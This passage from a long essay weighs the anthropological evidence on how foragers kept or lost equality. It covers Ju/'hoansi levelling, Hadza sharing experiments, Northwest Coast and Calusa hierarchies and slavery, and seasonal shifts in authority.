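Few people have recorded levelling as it happened. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner 2005) uses notes on 308 conversations, about half from 1974 and half from 1996–97. In blocks of three or four hours, Wiessner wrote down all the talk among groups of more than three people, except when people were drunk. In 1974 the Ju/'hoansi she lived with got at least 90 per cent of their living from hunting and gathering. By the 1990s they lived in permanent villages and got about 30 per cent from foraging. The subjects of criticism changed, but who criticised whom, and how, stayed much the same.

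Criticism came up in 171 conversations and praise in 22. People praised generosity in only one case. Wiessner explains that thanking people for food implies they have done something special, which puts the receiver in their debt, and debts threaten equality. Of the 171 cases of criticism, 22 per cent were joking, mockery or pantomime, 41 per cent were plain complaints, 35 per cent were harsh and 2 per cent came with violence.

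When two men repeatedly behaved like big shots, the sanctions against them escalated in the order expected from Boehm's ladder. People joked about them first. When the men did not change, the criticism turned harsh over the following days. The camp refused to share meat with one of them, who left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and gave the meat away.

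Big-shot behaviour accounted for 29 of the 235 complaints that Wiessner counted. Groups of three or more people took up all 29, as Boehm would predict, while individuals handled most complaints about neglected relatives. Group criticism also worked better, since people gave no visible response to only 30 per cent of complaints from groups, compared with 63 per cent of those from individuals. People considered "strong", who tended to be skilled at mediation, hunting or healing, were criticised about twice as often as average people. Average and weak people felt free to criticise them to their faces.

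Other details fit Boehm's picture less well. Only 43 of the 128 cases of group criticism involved everyone present. Wiessner thinks some people held back partly so that the target would keep enough friends to stay in camp and the group would not lose a useful member. The recognised owner of the land, usually the most respected person there, stayed out of 28 of the 45 cases he or she witnessed. Only five complaints were about low effort, although every camp had able people who produced far less than others. The main penalties for these people were low regard and fewer exchange partners.

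Campaigns against leaders could also have motives other than a desire for equality. In the later period, landowners and younger people in one village spent months trying to depose a leader who had married in. He had earned his position through hunting, healing, music and mediation, but he grew selfish as he aged, and much of the criticism was about the tea and sugar he consumed secretly. Wiessner thought the campaign was mainly a power struggle. Whenever the leader's reputation was about to reach a new low, he killed a large animal and shared the meat, or performed brilliantly for tourists, and he kept his position until he died.

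Of 124 cases of group criticism, 18 led to visible reform or a promise of it, and 11 caused the critics some trouble, such as tense relations or a broken tie. Since a purely selfish person might leave criticism to others, Wiessner looked for private benefits to those who took part. Fear of being criticised for staying out did not explain why people joined in, because in all her years with the Ju/'hoansi she had never seen anyone punished for that. Close relatives made up 19 per cent of those who joined a critic but only 10 per cent of the village, though most of those who joined were distant kin or unrelated. Showing off to attract a mate did not explain it either, since people of the age to seek one criticised least, and others regarded habitual critics as a necessary evil.

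She concluded that her results gave some support to strong reciprocity, the theory that people will make sacrifices to reward fairness and punish unfairness even when they can expect nothing in return. She added that everyone gains from living in a stable and harmonious camp, which makes the motive hard to separate from self-interest.

The Ju/'hoansi are not typical, however. In *The Evolution of Equality*, McCall and Widerquist distinguish strong from weak egalitarianism and place the Ju/'hoansi at the extreme strong end. People in a weakly egalitarian society differ little in rank or wealth, but they have no strict rules about sharing and put little effort into stopping one another from gaining status. Free movement and open access to food and weapons may be enough to keep them equal. McCall and Widerquist think strong egalitarianism arose where food supplies were unreliable over long periods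 and large areas, so that people needed partners in other territories who would take them in when food ran short in their own. If they are right, the second premise describes one way of maintaining equality that suited places like the Kalahari, and many other foragers may have stayed fairly equal with much less joint enforcement.

### Demand sharing, and what the Hadza do in private

Sharing shows the same mixture of motives. A hunter with more meat than his family can eat before it spoils gains little by defending the surplus, while neighbours who demand a share gain a lot by getting some. He gives way because the surplus is not worth a fight, and anthropologists who stress this motive call it tolerated theft. Refusal also brings social penalties. Thomson and colleagues found accounts of San who called stingy people "far-hearted" and pressed them to give until it hurt. Stibbard-Hawkes told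 Baylor University that equality often depends on "people who are arguing, demanding shares and even insulting people who have too much".

People also share to help relatives, repay past gifts and win respect. Wiessner reports that the Ju/'hoansi usually shared without anyone demanding it, and that people complained when someone had neglected a relative for a long time. Other accounts of the San describe sharing as mandatory. Both could be right if people share without being asked because they know what will happen if they don't. In that case, an observer can't tell from watching a meal whether the giver wanted to give.

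An experiment can separate a desire for equality from pressure to share by removing the pressure. Economists often use the dictator game, in which one player receives money or food and decides how much to give to another. Foragers have tended to give less in such games than Americans or Europeans, which is odd if they are unusually fond of equality. But the standard game only lets people give, while people in a forager camp also take. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) therefore let players give or take in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, which the journal PNAS Nexus published in February 2026.

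Researchers asked 117 Hadza to decide in private how to divide food between themselves and another member of the camp. Tokens stood for the food, according to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*. The player started with either more or less than the other person. The other person made no decisions in the game, so the player faced no argument or retaliation.

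When players started ahead, 40.9 per cent gave something away and 30 per cent took even more. When they started behind, 58.8 per cent took from the other person, often more than they needed to draw level. The most common choice overall was to take everything. The food ended up divided fairly evenly only when the player had started with less, and that was partly because players who took too much and players who took nothing averaged out. Men and younger people were more likely than others to share when they started ahead.

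Smith and colleagues found that few players were wholly selfish, but most accepted inequality when it favoured them and objected when it favoured someone else. They conclude that widespread food sharing doesn't require a private wish for fairness. People could share because others demand it, or because others expect them to follow rules of fairness.

The game cannot separate the effect of demands from that of rules, because playing in private removed both. Earlier experiments suggest that the rules matter. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* describes experiments in which researchers asked Hadza to contribute honey-filled straws to a common pot. How much people put in depended on the norms of their current camp, which changed as they moved, and not on any lasting generosity or stinginess of their own.

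Hadza who had more contact with outside cultures were more willing to accept having less than the other player. Kristopher Smith, who led the study, told Spokane Public Radio (*Are people wired to be greedy or generous?*, 2026) that this leads to more inequality because they are "not willing to take when they have less". Their reluctance would do no harm if people gave freely, but taking is part of what kept shares equal among the Hadza. The type of good may also matter. Stibbard-Hawkes finds that the Hadza expect people to share hunted meat but have very different ideas about cash and grain.

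### A shared value or a standoff

Foragers might stay equal because they believe in equality, or because each person wants more than the rest and none can get it. In the second case, anyone who became too strong to resist would take what they could, whereas a person who valued equality for its own sake would still hold back.

Wiessner's work is the best evidence that equality is a shared value. Ju/'hoansi joined in criticising big shots they had no personal quarrel with, and nobody made them do it. They agreed on what was fair. They accepted that some people would own more than others after meeting their obligations, and they told those who complained out of jealousy to be quiet. People can also keep such norms without moving constantly. The Tsimane of Bolivia, who garden as well as forage and move less, still decide by consensus and penalise people who boast or hoard.

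The Hadza experiment suggests that equality is a standoff, and so does some of the evidence from foragers who settle down. When the Lanoh, foragers and traders in Malaysia, moved into larger communities in the late twentieth century, competition for leadership increased and elders began to influence younger people's decisions more. The elders justified this as good for cohesion and security. The simpler explanation is that young people had fewer ways to escape the elders, though the Lanoh's ideals may have changed.

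Boehm's theory combines the two readings. Notes on his argument from SIUE, a university in Illinois, give the guiding maxim as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." Each member has a selfish reason to stop the others from dominating, and because they all share that reason, they can agree on a rule. In an extract in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, however, Boehm writes of "potentially explosive political tension" in any such group.

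The evidence fits this combination better than either reading alone. The Ju/'hoansi and the Hadza have real norms against hoarding and bossing, but people seem to apply them to others more readily than to themselves. The Hadza game is weaker evidence about power than about food, though, because someone who would secretly take all the tokens might still refuse to give or obey orders.

Arguments that rest on rough parity of power, including those about AI, depend on people holding back because others can check them. If foragers had stayed equal because everyone sincerely wanted equality, a person who gained overwhelming power might have kept treating the rest as equals, and losing parity would matter less. A coalition still needs shared norms before it can act, but its members need only want to restrain one another.

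Enforcement can fail when restraining others becomes too dangerous, as it did among the Ju/'hoansi. Mocking people or complaining about them had carried little risk while people were sober and fights were rare. As alcohol spread, homicide rose enormously between 1993 and 2003, and offenders "walked away with few consequences". Wiessner attributes this to the risk of punishing them, which had become so great that even people who would once have accepted some harm to themselves to punish others were no longer willing to.

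## Foragers with chiefs, nobles and slaves

The Ju/'hoansi, the Hadza and the Mbuti lived in small camps that people could leave. Other foragers also got nearly all their food from the wild, but they lived in large villages under hereditary chiefs, and some of them owned slaves. Foraging therefore does not by itself make people equal. The first premise concerns only mobile foragers, so these complex foragers do not refute it. They matter more for the third, because people in the Pleistocene might have lived either way.

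According to Singh and Glowacki, complex foragers live much more densely than mobile foragers, some in villages of more than 1,000 people. These societies give high status to people who gather a surplus and hand it out. Singh and Glowacki warn against equating "complex" with Woodburn's "delayed-return", since even the Ju/'hoansi sometimes kept dried meat for weeks or months.

### Nobles and slaves on the Northwest Coast

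The Tlingit, the Haida, the Nuu-chah-nulth and their neighbours lived along the Pacific coast from Alaska southwards. They ate salmon and other fish that swim upriver to spawn, along with sea mammals and wild plants. They grew no maize, beans or squash, yet they lived more densely than the native farmers of North America. They spent winter in large coastal villages and spring and summer in smaller groups.

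In *Many Seasons Ago*, Wengrow and Graeber (2018) compare Northwest Coast households to the noble estates of medieval Europe. Each household had 100 to 200 members, divided into hereditary ranks of nobles, commoners and slaves. Only nobles could deal with the guardian spirits who conferred titles, and the titles determined what an estate possessed. At competitive feasts called potlatches, a noble host tried to humble his rivals by giving away or destroying wealth. Wengrow and Graeber find no stable government above the household, though some chiefs led several villages for part of the year.

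John Jewitt, an English blacksmith, left a rare account of living under this system as a slave. In March 1803 the people of Nootka Sound, on Vancouver Island, stormed the ship *Boston* and killed everyone aboard except Jewitt and one other man. Jewitt spent more than two years as a slave of Maquina, the leading title-holder. Some of Maquina's people wanted to kill him because they feared he would bring revenge from other ships, but Maquina refused. Jewitt estimated that Maquina owned about fifty other slaves. Other title-holders had up to twelve, and nobody without a title could own any. Donald (1985), in *Captives or Slaves?*, calculates from these figures that slaves made up at least 15 to 20 per cent of the villages under Maquina's leadership. The calculation rests on one captive's guesses, which a professional writer later worked up into a popular book.

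Donald compares Jewitt with John Gyles, an English boy whom raiders captured in Maine in 1689 and who lived for six years among the Maliseet. The Maliseet hunted, gathered and grew maize, but had almost no powerful leaders. Gyles's master was an ordinary man who went hungry when Gyles did. At each dance, the master had to hand over a ransom, such as a bag of corn or a blanket, to save Gyles from torture. Most North American peoples gradually adopted such captives into a family, and the captives' children were ordinary members of the group. In this comparison, the people who did some farming were more equal than those who lived by fishing and hunting.

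Slavery on the Northwest Coast was permanent and passed to a slave's children, according to Berg's *Indigenous Slavery on the Northwest Pacific Coast* (2019). Raiders captured people, many of them women and children, and traders sold them from one community to the next. Enslaved women preserved salmon, cooked, and fetched wood and water, and owners prostituted some of them to European sailors. Enslaved men built canoes and houses and fought beside their masters. Access Genealogy's *Indian Slavery and Slaves*, a repost of an older reference article, calls this servitude rather mild because owners generally fed their slaves well. But White (2023), in *To Admonish or Abolish*, points out that owners could kill their slaves at will. These killings were usually part of a ritual or a potlatch.

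Some scholars object to the word "slave" as a Western label that distorts relations on the coast. The Stó:lō also seem to have been more ambivalent about the practice than other peoples. Donald keeps the word because these captives, unlike Gyles, did not become members of their captors' families.

Estimates of the enslaved share vary a great deal:

| People counted | Share enslaved | Reported by |
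|---|---|---|
| Maquina's villages, 1803–05 | at least 15–20% | Donald |
| Nuu-chah-nulth villages, 1830s–40s | 25–30% | Berg |
| Two leading chiefs' villages on the Columbia River | 47% and 31% | Berg |
| Tlingit | about 33% | Access Genealogy |
| British territory west of the Rockies, 1845 | about 7% | White |
| Northern coast, about 1840 | 5%, a deliberately low figure | Berg |

The highest figures come from the villages of powerful chiefs, who owned the most slaves. The estimate of 7 per cent includes inland peoples as well. According to Leland Donald's 1997 book, which White cites for the coast as a whole, slaves made up from 1 or 2 per cent of the population in some villages to 30 per cent in others, and 15 to 20 per cent was common. The 15 to 20 per cent range is probably the best single estimate for the nineteenth century.

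Slaves may have made up a smaller share of the population in earlier times, because the fur trade enlarged slavery. Nearly three hundred ships came to the coast for sea otter furs in the last twenty years of the eighteenth century. Once hunters had killed most of the otters around Nootka Sound, the people there bought furs from groups farther along the coast and paid for them partly in slaves. But slavery is much older than the trade. Berg cites words for "slave" in more than thirty coastal languages, and burials from between 500 BC and AD 500 that probably include slaves. Ames (2001), in *Slaves, Chiefs and Labour on the Northern Northwest Coast*, traces an elite there back at least 3,000 years but finds slavery far harder to document. Nobody knows what share of the population was enslaved before Europeans came.

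The foragers of California, just to the south, kept almost no slaves, though they too lived densely in a rich country. Some, such as the Yurok, had private foraging grounds and shell money. One explanation is that their staple food was less worth stealing. People on the Northwest Coast had to clean and dry their salmon soon after catching it, so a winter store had already taken weeks of work. Californians stored their acorns with little preparation and left the hard work of grinding and leaching until just before eating them.

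Wengrow and Graeber object that raiders on the Northwest Coast mostly wanted people, not fish. Nobles considered menial work beneath them, and low-ranking commoners moved to a rival household if a chief pressed them too hard. During the salmon runs, when more workers meant more food for the winter, chiefs ran short of workers they could control, so they raided their enemies for them. Wengrow and Graeber suggest that Californians rejected slavery partly to set themselves apart from their northern neighbours, but admit that this explanation is not definitive.

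### The Calusa kingdom

The Calusa of southwest Florida had a far larger government than the household chiefs of the Northwest Coast. When the Spanish described them in the mid-1500s, one hereditary ruler governed 50 to 60 villages for life, according to Singh and Glowacki. His domain was larger than Switzerland and covered the Florida peninsula south of Tampa and Cape Canaveral, including the Keys. IFLScience puts the population at about 20,000. The ruler collected tribute and supported full-time priests and soldiers.

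The Calusa planted a little squash and papaya and tended chilli peppers, so they don't meet Lee and Daly's strict definition of foragers, but these plants added very little to their diet. Their raids on farming communities complicate the case more, because some of their food may have come from other people's fields. Singh and Glowacki nevertheless attribute the Calusa's surplus to fish and other aquatic food. At Mound Key, their capital, the Calusa built large enclosures of shell and sediment around pools, probably to trap and store fish.

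In 1566 the king received the Spanish governor, Pedro Menéndez de Avilés, in a building that could hold 2,000 people standing, and more than 4,000 gathered for the ceremonies, according to the Museum of the Islands. National Geographic (2018) reported that archaeologists had found the first known traces of this building. The king had the power of life and death over his subjects, who believed he could intercede with the spirits that kept their surroundings productive. Commoners supplied the nobility with food. Slaves ranked below the commoners, and the Museum of Florida History notes that some were shipwrecked Spaniards.

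These descriptions date from half a century after the Calusa first met Spaniards, and some of the king's wealth, such as gold from wrecked galleons, was new. But the kingdom predated their arrival. The Florida Museum of Natural History dates its growth to the centuries after AD 1000, when the Calusa used military force and collected tribute along trade routes hundreds of miles long.

### Fisher-foragers in New Guinea

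On the coast of New Guinea, peoples such as the Asmat lived on fish, other aquatic food and sago, a starch from palm trunks. Singh and Glowacki record that these peoples had large groups and inequality as late as 1960, and villages of more than 1,000 people were not unusual. After colonial governments took control and the threat of war declined, large communities split into smaller ones, apparently because people had lived together partly for protection. An anthropologist who arrived a generation later could easily have mistaken the small groups for the original way of life.

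The densest of these populations reached 2,500 people per 100 square kilometres, compared with 10 to 16 among the Ju/'hoansi. Singh and Glowacki use these figures to show that a rare way of life can still include many people. If 499 of 500 territories, each covering 100 square kilometres, had Ju/'hoansi densities, those 499 would hold between 4,990 and 7,984 people. The remaining territory, at the highest New Guinean density, would hold 2,500, or 24 to 33 per cent of the whole population. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the most crowded foragers in New Guinea and doesn't show how often such places existed in the past.

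### Thirty-four regions

Singh and Glowacki list examples of settled or partly settled foragers from 34 regions. They mark each example for up to four traits: reduced mobility, large groups, inequality and the management of wild resources. All 34 are marked for reduced mobility, because the list includes only foragers with that trait. Half of them, 17, are also marked for inequality. Another 13 are marked only for reduced mobility, and the remaining four are also marked for large groups or resource management, but not for inequality.

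| Region | Examples | With inequality | Reduced mobility only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Middle East | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rest of Eurasia | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Oceania | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| North America | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| South America | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Singh and Glowacki mark a society as unequal if it had formal ranks, coercive authority or large differences in wealth. Any one of these is enough, so the 17 marked societies did not all have chiefs, let alone slaves. Some other societies may be unmarked because evidence is missing. Most of the examples are known only from archaeology, and graves and house floors may not preserve every difference of rank. All five societies on the list that lasted beyond 1700, when outsiders could describe them, are marked as unequal.

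The list also cannot show how common inequality was among foragers in general, because Singh and Glowacki chose the examples for their low mobility. It does show that settled foragers were widespread and that many of them were unequal.

### Why some foragers had chiefs

Where food is dense and reliable, people gain less by moving on, so they stay put. Singh and Glowacki set out three possible explanations for why this would lead to chiefs: coordination, war and control of the best places.

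People who live close together need someone to settle their quarrels and organise shared work. The number of possible quarrels grows much faster than the population. A camp of 25 people contains 300 pairs who might fall out, while a village of 1,000 contains 499,500. In a small camp, one side can move away until tempers cool. A family with a solid house, a winter's supply of dried fish and a place on a good river would lose a lot by leaving, so it has more reason to accept a leader's judgement. If the need for such a leader never ends, his position can become a permanent office. The peoples of the Great Plains gave military societies authority to keep order during buffalo hunts, war raids and tribal gatherings, when many people had to act together.

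Singh and Glowacki's list fits this explanation. Of the 15 examples with large groups, 13 have inequality, compared with 4 of the other 19. But inequality could also lead to large groups, since a rich chief attracts followers. And the need for a coordinator does not explain why his son should inherit the job or his household should eat better than the rest.

War over valuable places, such as good salmon rivers, could produce chiefs. Groups form alliances to seize and defend these places, and they fight better under a commander. People obey him because they could lose their food or their freedom if they are defeated. Once he has loyal fighters and a share of the captives, he can use both to impose his will on his own group. The Calusa army and the slave raids of the Northwest Coast fit this account. The break-up of the New Guinea villages is weaker support, because it suggests that war held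 large communities together but not that it gave them chiefs.

If chiefs' power came from controlling the best places, how much they could take from followers depended on what those followers could get elsewhere. Suppose a chief's family holds a stretch of river where a follower produces 100 units of food a year, and the follower could get 40 somewhere else. He is better off staying as long as he keeps more than 40, so the chief can take up to 60. If the follower could get 90 elsewhere, the chief could take only 10, even though the follower works just as hard and catches just as many fish.

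Followers can also fight. If *y* is what a follower produces, *w* is what he would have after leaving and *r* is what he can expect on average from rebelling, the most the chief can take is

$$T_{\max} = y - \max(w, r)$$

Suppose again that leaving is worth 40, but that the followers have an even chance of overthrowing the chief. Each keeps his full 100 if they win and gets nothing if they lose. Rebellion is then worth 50 on average, so the chief can safely take only 50. Now suppose that rebellion is hopeless and that having to move house lowers the value of leaving by 15, to 25. The chief can then take 75. War has a similar effect, because the risk of meeting raiders on the road makes leaving less worthwhile.

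In this model, a chief needs a rich place with poorer ones around it, and he has to be able to keep other people out. If every stretch of river were equally good and open to newcomers, nobody would give up anything to stay on one of them. Mattison, Smith and colleagues likewise argue in *The Evolution of Inequality* that inequality depends fundamentally on whether people can defend their wealth.

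The Pacific coast of North America is a good place to test these explanations because its foraging societies varied so much. In *Explaining Inequality in Northwest Coast and Native California Societies*, Smith and Codding describe a range from fairly egalitarian communities in much of California, which lived mainly on plants, to fishing societies with hereditary elites and slaves. Across 89 societies on this coast, inequality was greater where people relied on and owned concentrated runs of fish, mostly salmon, than where they relied on wild plants. This favours the explanation based on control of good places over the other two, though a salmon river also gives people something to fight over and a reason to crowd together.

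Hampton, Walsh and colleagues report that lasting inequality emerged at the Bridge River site in British Columbia about 1,200 to 1,300 years ago, when the area was crowded and the salmon runs were unstable. This complicates the usual emphasis on reliable food, though the bargaining model could still account for the inequality if crowding and bad years left people with fewer good places to go. Hampton and colleagues also consider a gentler explanation, that heads of households displayed their wealth to attract and keep members.

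### Late exceptions or a regular result of rich habitats

Many writers on human evolution leave complex foragers out. Boehm excluded them from a database of 150 forager societies that he considered suitable for comparison with the Late Pleistocene. The anthropologist Frank Marlowe thought that settled foragers "may not have been rare" just before the Holocene but wanted to exclude them from models of earlier periods. Singh and Glowacki identify three reasons for excluding complex foragers: they seem anomalous, they have left few known traces from the Pleistocene, and they rely on fish and shellfish, which people supposedly learned to exploit only recently.

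Complex foragers appear late in the known record. Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli, in *Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, write that sustained evidence of institutionalised inequality is nearly absent until about 12,000 years ago. Singh and Glowacki's list adds little earlier evidence. Only five of its 34 examples begin before the Holocene, and only two of those are marked for inequality: the Early Natufians of the Middle East and the hunters of mammoth, bison and horse on the Russian Plain. Older ranked societies could have existed without leaving a trace.

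Complex foragers are harder to dismiss as exceptions once the Holocene had begun. They lived on every inhabited continent. Some fished, while others hunted gazelles, bowhead whales or the wild relatives of the llama, or gathered wild cereals. In many of these places, including Japan, the Levant, the Nile valley and southern Scandinavia, foragers had taken up farming or given way to farmers before anthropologists began their fieldwork, so complex foragers look rarer in the ethnographic record than they were. Singh and Glowacki also mention a survey of biological anthropology textbooks published between 2006 and 2014, none of which discussed complex foragers.

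But a rich habitat does not guarantee a hierarchy. Half of the settled foragers on the list are not marked as unequal, and most Californian foragers lived well without owning slaves. The evidence supports the weaker claim that foragers often developed lasting ranks where they could defend good food sources and ordinary people had nowhere better to go.

### What followers and slaves could do

Rough parity between chiefs and commoners persisted on the Northwest Coast. An elder advised a young Nuu-chah-nulth chief to take good care of his people, because "if your people don't like you, you're nothing". Commoners could join another household, and rival nobles competed for them with feasts and entertainment. In the bargaining model, this competition makes leaving more valuable, so a chief could be far richer than his followers and still have to please them. Rebellion and assassination would also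 have been possible in a household of one or two hundred people, though the evidence from this coast is mainly about leaving.

The Calusa king had probably gone much further. A family that wanted to escape him had to leave a territory larger than Switzerland, and anyone who plotted against him faced professional soldiers and a widespread belief that his prayers kept the fish coming. But he was not safe from everybody, and Archaeology's *Searching for the Fisher Kings* reports that the Calusa wanted an alliance with the Spanish in 1566 partly to help ward off threats. It is unclear how easily his own nobles could have removed him.

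Slaves could not leave as easily as commoners, which is why chiefs captured workers, by Wengrow and Graeber's account. Raiders often took their captives a long way from home. In 1795 some Chinook told a British captain about a raid that had taken them 150 to 230 miles up the Columbia River and then on a ten-day paddle across a lake. They said they had killed all the men of a large village and brought back the women and children. Tlingit and Haida expeditions travelled as far as 1,000 kilometres. A woman taken that far had no relatives nearby to hide or avenge her, and if she fled, the people she met on the way home might have enslaved her again. If she produced 100 units of food, needed 30 to stay alive and could expect almost nothing from running away, her owner could take about 70.

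Slaves might have done better by acting together. They made up nearly half of one Columbia River village, and men who fought in their masters' wars must sometimes have had weapons. But many slaves were women and children, and traders mixed people from distant communities who may not have shared a language. Donald and Berg describe no revolts, but the Chetco of Oregon told a story in which their ancestors enslaved a peaceful and skilful people, grew fat and lazy on their work, and woke after a feast to find that they had all escaped.

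Escape became easier in the nineteenth century, when British naval ships and mission stations began to offer refuge. In 1868 the missionary William Duncan asked a visiting admiral what to do about three slaves who had fled to his settlement at Metlakatla. The admiral said he would not take slaves from their owners by force but would feel justified in protecting any who reached the mission or a ship. Slavery had almost disappeared from the coast of British Columbia by the 1890s. White attributes this less to any British campaign than to epidemics, the decline of raiding and the growing number of slaves who had somewhere to run.

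## Societies that change their politics with the season

The Kwakiutl of the Northwest Coast were more hierarchical in winter than in summer. They spent the winter in large villages, where nobles and commoners took ranked places in religious brotherhoods. In summer they split into smaller clans, which still had ranks but were less formal and less coercive. An ethnographer who visited only in summer would have missed the stricter winter hierarchy.

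Wengrow and Graeber (2015), in *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, take such changes as a clue that Pleistocene foragers also alternated "consciously and deliberately" between hierarchy and equality. They think the same people could live both ways within a year, whereas Singh and Glowacki's diverse histories model has ranked and equal societies in different places. Wengrow and Graeber developed the idea in their 2021 book, *The Dawn of Everything*, which argues that people alternated between small and large societies for most of the last 30,000 to 40,000 years, according to Science News' *‘The Dawn of Everything’ rewrites 40,000 years of human history*.

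Chimpanzees also gather and scatter as the food supply changes. Wengrow and Graeber argue that only humans change their laws, rituals and leaders when they do so.

### Four peoples and two directions

In an essay written in 1904–5, the French sociologist Marcel Mauss and Henri Beuchat described how Inuit social life changed with the season. In summer, families scattered to fish and hunt caribou, each group under a single male elder who could coerce its members, including his sons. People insisted on their property rights and sometimes marked their weapons as their own. In winter, families gathered on the coast in communal houses of wood, whale rib and stone. There they won prestige by giving things away, and leaders had to persuade. Mauss concluded that the Inuit had two systems of law and religion, one for each season.

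On the Great Plains, authority was harsher when people gathered. Robert Lowie, an American anthropologist who had worked with the Crow, described this pattern in a 1948 lecture. Peoples such as the Cheyenne and the Lakota lived in small, mobile bands for much of the year and came together in late summer for a buffalo hunt and the rituals that followed. A police force, often one of the men's military clubs, stopped anyone from hunting early. In most tribes the police took an offender's meat, whipped him and destroyed his property, and they killed him if he resisted. In a murder case the same men could only use persuasion. Lowie wrote that once the tribe had split into small bands again, people needed no special organisation to discipline them.

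In 1944, Claude Lévi-Strauss published a study of chiefs among the Nambikwara of Brazil. The Nambikwara gardened in hilltop villages of several hundred people during the rainy season and foraged in small bands during the dry season. A chief directed his band on its travels but acted mainly as a mediator in the village. If he had guided people well in the dry season, many of them would settle with him when the rains came.

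The Kwakiutl marked the change of season by changing their names. During their Midwinter Ceremonial, performers known as bear dancers and fool dancers had police powers, which ended with the performance.

| People | When gathered | When scattered | Authority stronger in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inuit | Winter: communal houses, leaders persuade | Summer: families under a male elder | Small groups |
| Plains peoples | Late summer: police can whip or kill | Much of the year: bands without police | The gathering |
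| Nambikwara | Rainy season: chief mediates | Dry season: chief directs a band | Small groups |
| Kwakiutl | Winter: strict ranks | Summer: looser ranks | The gathering |

The cases split evenly, and Wengrow and Graeber themselves write that "there is no pattern here". They argue that the important fact is that authority changed at all, because people who dismantled a system of command every year knew that no social order was permanent.

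The French anthropologist Pierre Clastres argued in 1974 that peoples without rulers deliberately keep anyone from gaining the power to command. His critics asked how they could guard against something they had never experienced. Wengrow and Graeber answer that some of them had experienced it for several months of every year. The Gê and Bororo of central Brazil, for example, left their villages each year to travel in bands under the authority of male elders. Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy is easier to understand if people knew first-hand what they were trying to prevent.

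### Whether people chose the change

Group size alone cannot explain these cases, because authority grew in large Plains camps but weakened when Inuit families gathered in winter. People's circumstances could explain each case. On the Plains, one impatient hunter could frighten off the herd and leave the whole camp hungry, so nearly everyone had a reason to support the police. An Inuit son may have had no other household within reach in summer, but in winter he lived among families who might take his side. By the bargaining model used above for chiefs and followers, leaving was a better option for him in winter, so his father could demand less. This explanation is speculative, but it shows how authority could rise and fall without anyone planning it.

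The Kwakiutl names are good evidence that people were aware of the change, but being aware of it does not mean they chose it. Schoolchildren, for example, know that different rules apply in the holidays without having made the rules for either period.

The Inuit case also fits Boehm's theory better than it first appears, because the equals in that theory are the heads of households. The Inuit elder ruled a family group in summer, but when several families lived together in winter, no family head could command the others. The seasonal change might therefore have been a move from family life to community life, while the family heads remained equals throughout the year.

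It is unclear how much the power of Nambikwara chiefs changed with the seasons. The anthropologist Cecilia Padilla-Iglesias writes in *Seasons of Change* (American Scientist, 2025) that leaders lost their coercive power when the rains returned. But Wengrow and Graeber say Lévi-Strauss's chiefs were never petty tyrants, and a man who had to compete for next season's followers could not have coerced them much. Wengrow and Graeber also concede that Lévi-Strauss did not draw special attention to the seasonal difference in politics.

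Even the two seasons may have been less distinct than Lévi-Strauss thought. Paul Aspelin, who did fieldwork about thirty years later, found that the Nambikwara got food in many of the same ways in the wet and dry seasons. Lévi-Strauss replied in 1976 that missionaries who had lived with them for ten years confirmed the earlier accounts, and that new roads and airfields might have changed how people moved. Both men could be right about the years they knew. Either way, the Nambikwara gardened, so they are an uncertain guide to people who lived before farming.

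The Kwakiutl lived on wild food, but their summers were not egalitarian, because the clans kept their ranks and slaves remained slaves.

The Plains police are the clearest example of severe seasonal coercion, but mounted buffalo hunting could not have existed in the Pleistocene because it depended on horses descended from those Europeans brought to the Americas. MacLeod (1937), in *Police and Punishment Among Native Americans of the Plains*, reports that horses made up much of people's wealth and that police punished offenders by killing their horses. Some of these peoples were also recent arrivals on the Plains. The Dakota, for instance, still lived in the grass and woodlands of Minnesota in the early eighteenth century.

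American Indians hunted bison for thousands of years, long before they had horses, according to ND Studies, an educational site on North Dakota's history. Hunters on foot would also have had to keep anyone from startling the herd, and they may have appointed police to do so. But Lowie and MacLeod drew on accounts of people who rode horses, many of whom also carried guns.

Of these societies, only the Inuit lived without gardens, horses or hereditary nobles. They are a reasonable comparison for Ice Age Europe, which had sharply different seasons and migrating herds, but a poorer one for the tropics. Wengrow and Graeber use seasonal politics to explain Ice Age Europe's rich burials and mammoth-bone houses.

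### Knight's objections

In *Wrong About (Almost) Everything*, a review of the 2021 book, Chris Knight, an anthropologist at University College London, welcomes the idea that power could swing back and forth, which resembles a theory he published in 1991. But he points out that humans evolved in Africa, where he thinks the moon mattered more than the seasons. Among forest foragers in the Congo Basin, women encourage men to show off their courage and strength, defy them in an all-female ritual called Ngoku, and then playfully yield to them. Morna Finnegan, who studied the ritual, describes a "pendulum of power" between the sexes.

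In Knight's example, women and men take turns asserting themselves, which keeps either sex from dominating. This is quite different from a society that alternates between equality and hierarchy. His emphasis on the moon is more speculative, since it depends on a larger theory about menstruation and the origins of culture. Living in Africa also does not rule out seasonal change. Much of the continent has wet and dry seasons, and Wengrow and Graeber had already noted in 2015 that the ancient occupants of Blombos Cave in South Africa seem to have moved with the seasons.

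Knight also objects that the book begins its story only about 30,000 years ago, although people in Africa were using pigments and beads much earlier. This matters for the argument about inherited dispositions because 30,000 years is about a tenth of the time anatomically modern humans have existed. Even if every society had alternated since then, the previous nine-tenths could have been as egalitarian as Boehm believed.

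Graeber and Wengrow mocked Boehm for supposing that humans "all chose to live just one way" for about 200,000 years. Knight replies that Boehm described a gradual spread: one band invented an egalitarian order, its neighbours saw the advantages, and the practice spread from continent to continent. Knight is right, and 200,000 years is also twice as long as the period Boehm preferred. But Boehm did write that humans "basically were egalitarian" before twelve thousand years ago, so Graeber and Wengrow were right about the outcome he had in mind.

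Knight also describes their theory unfairly. He says they think people who have had a period of freedom will choose oppression "just to make a change". The cases can be explained without that motive. People on the Plains had a good reason to put up with the police, because the hunt fed them.

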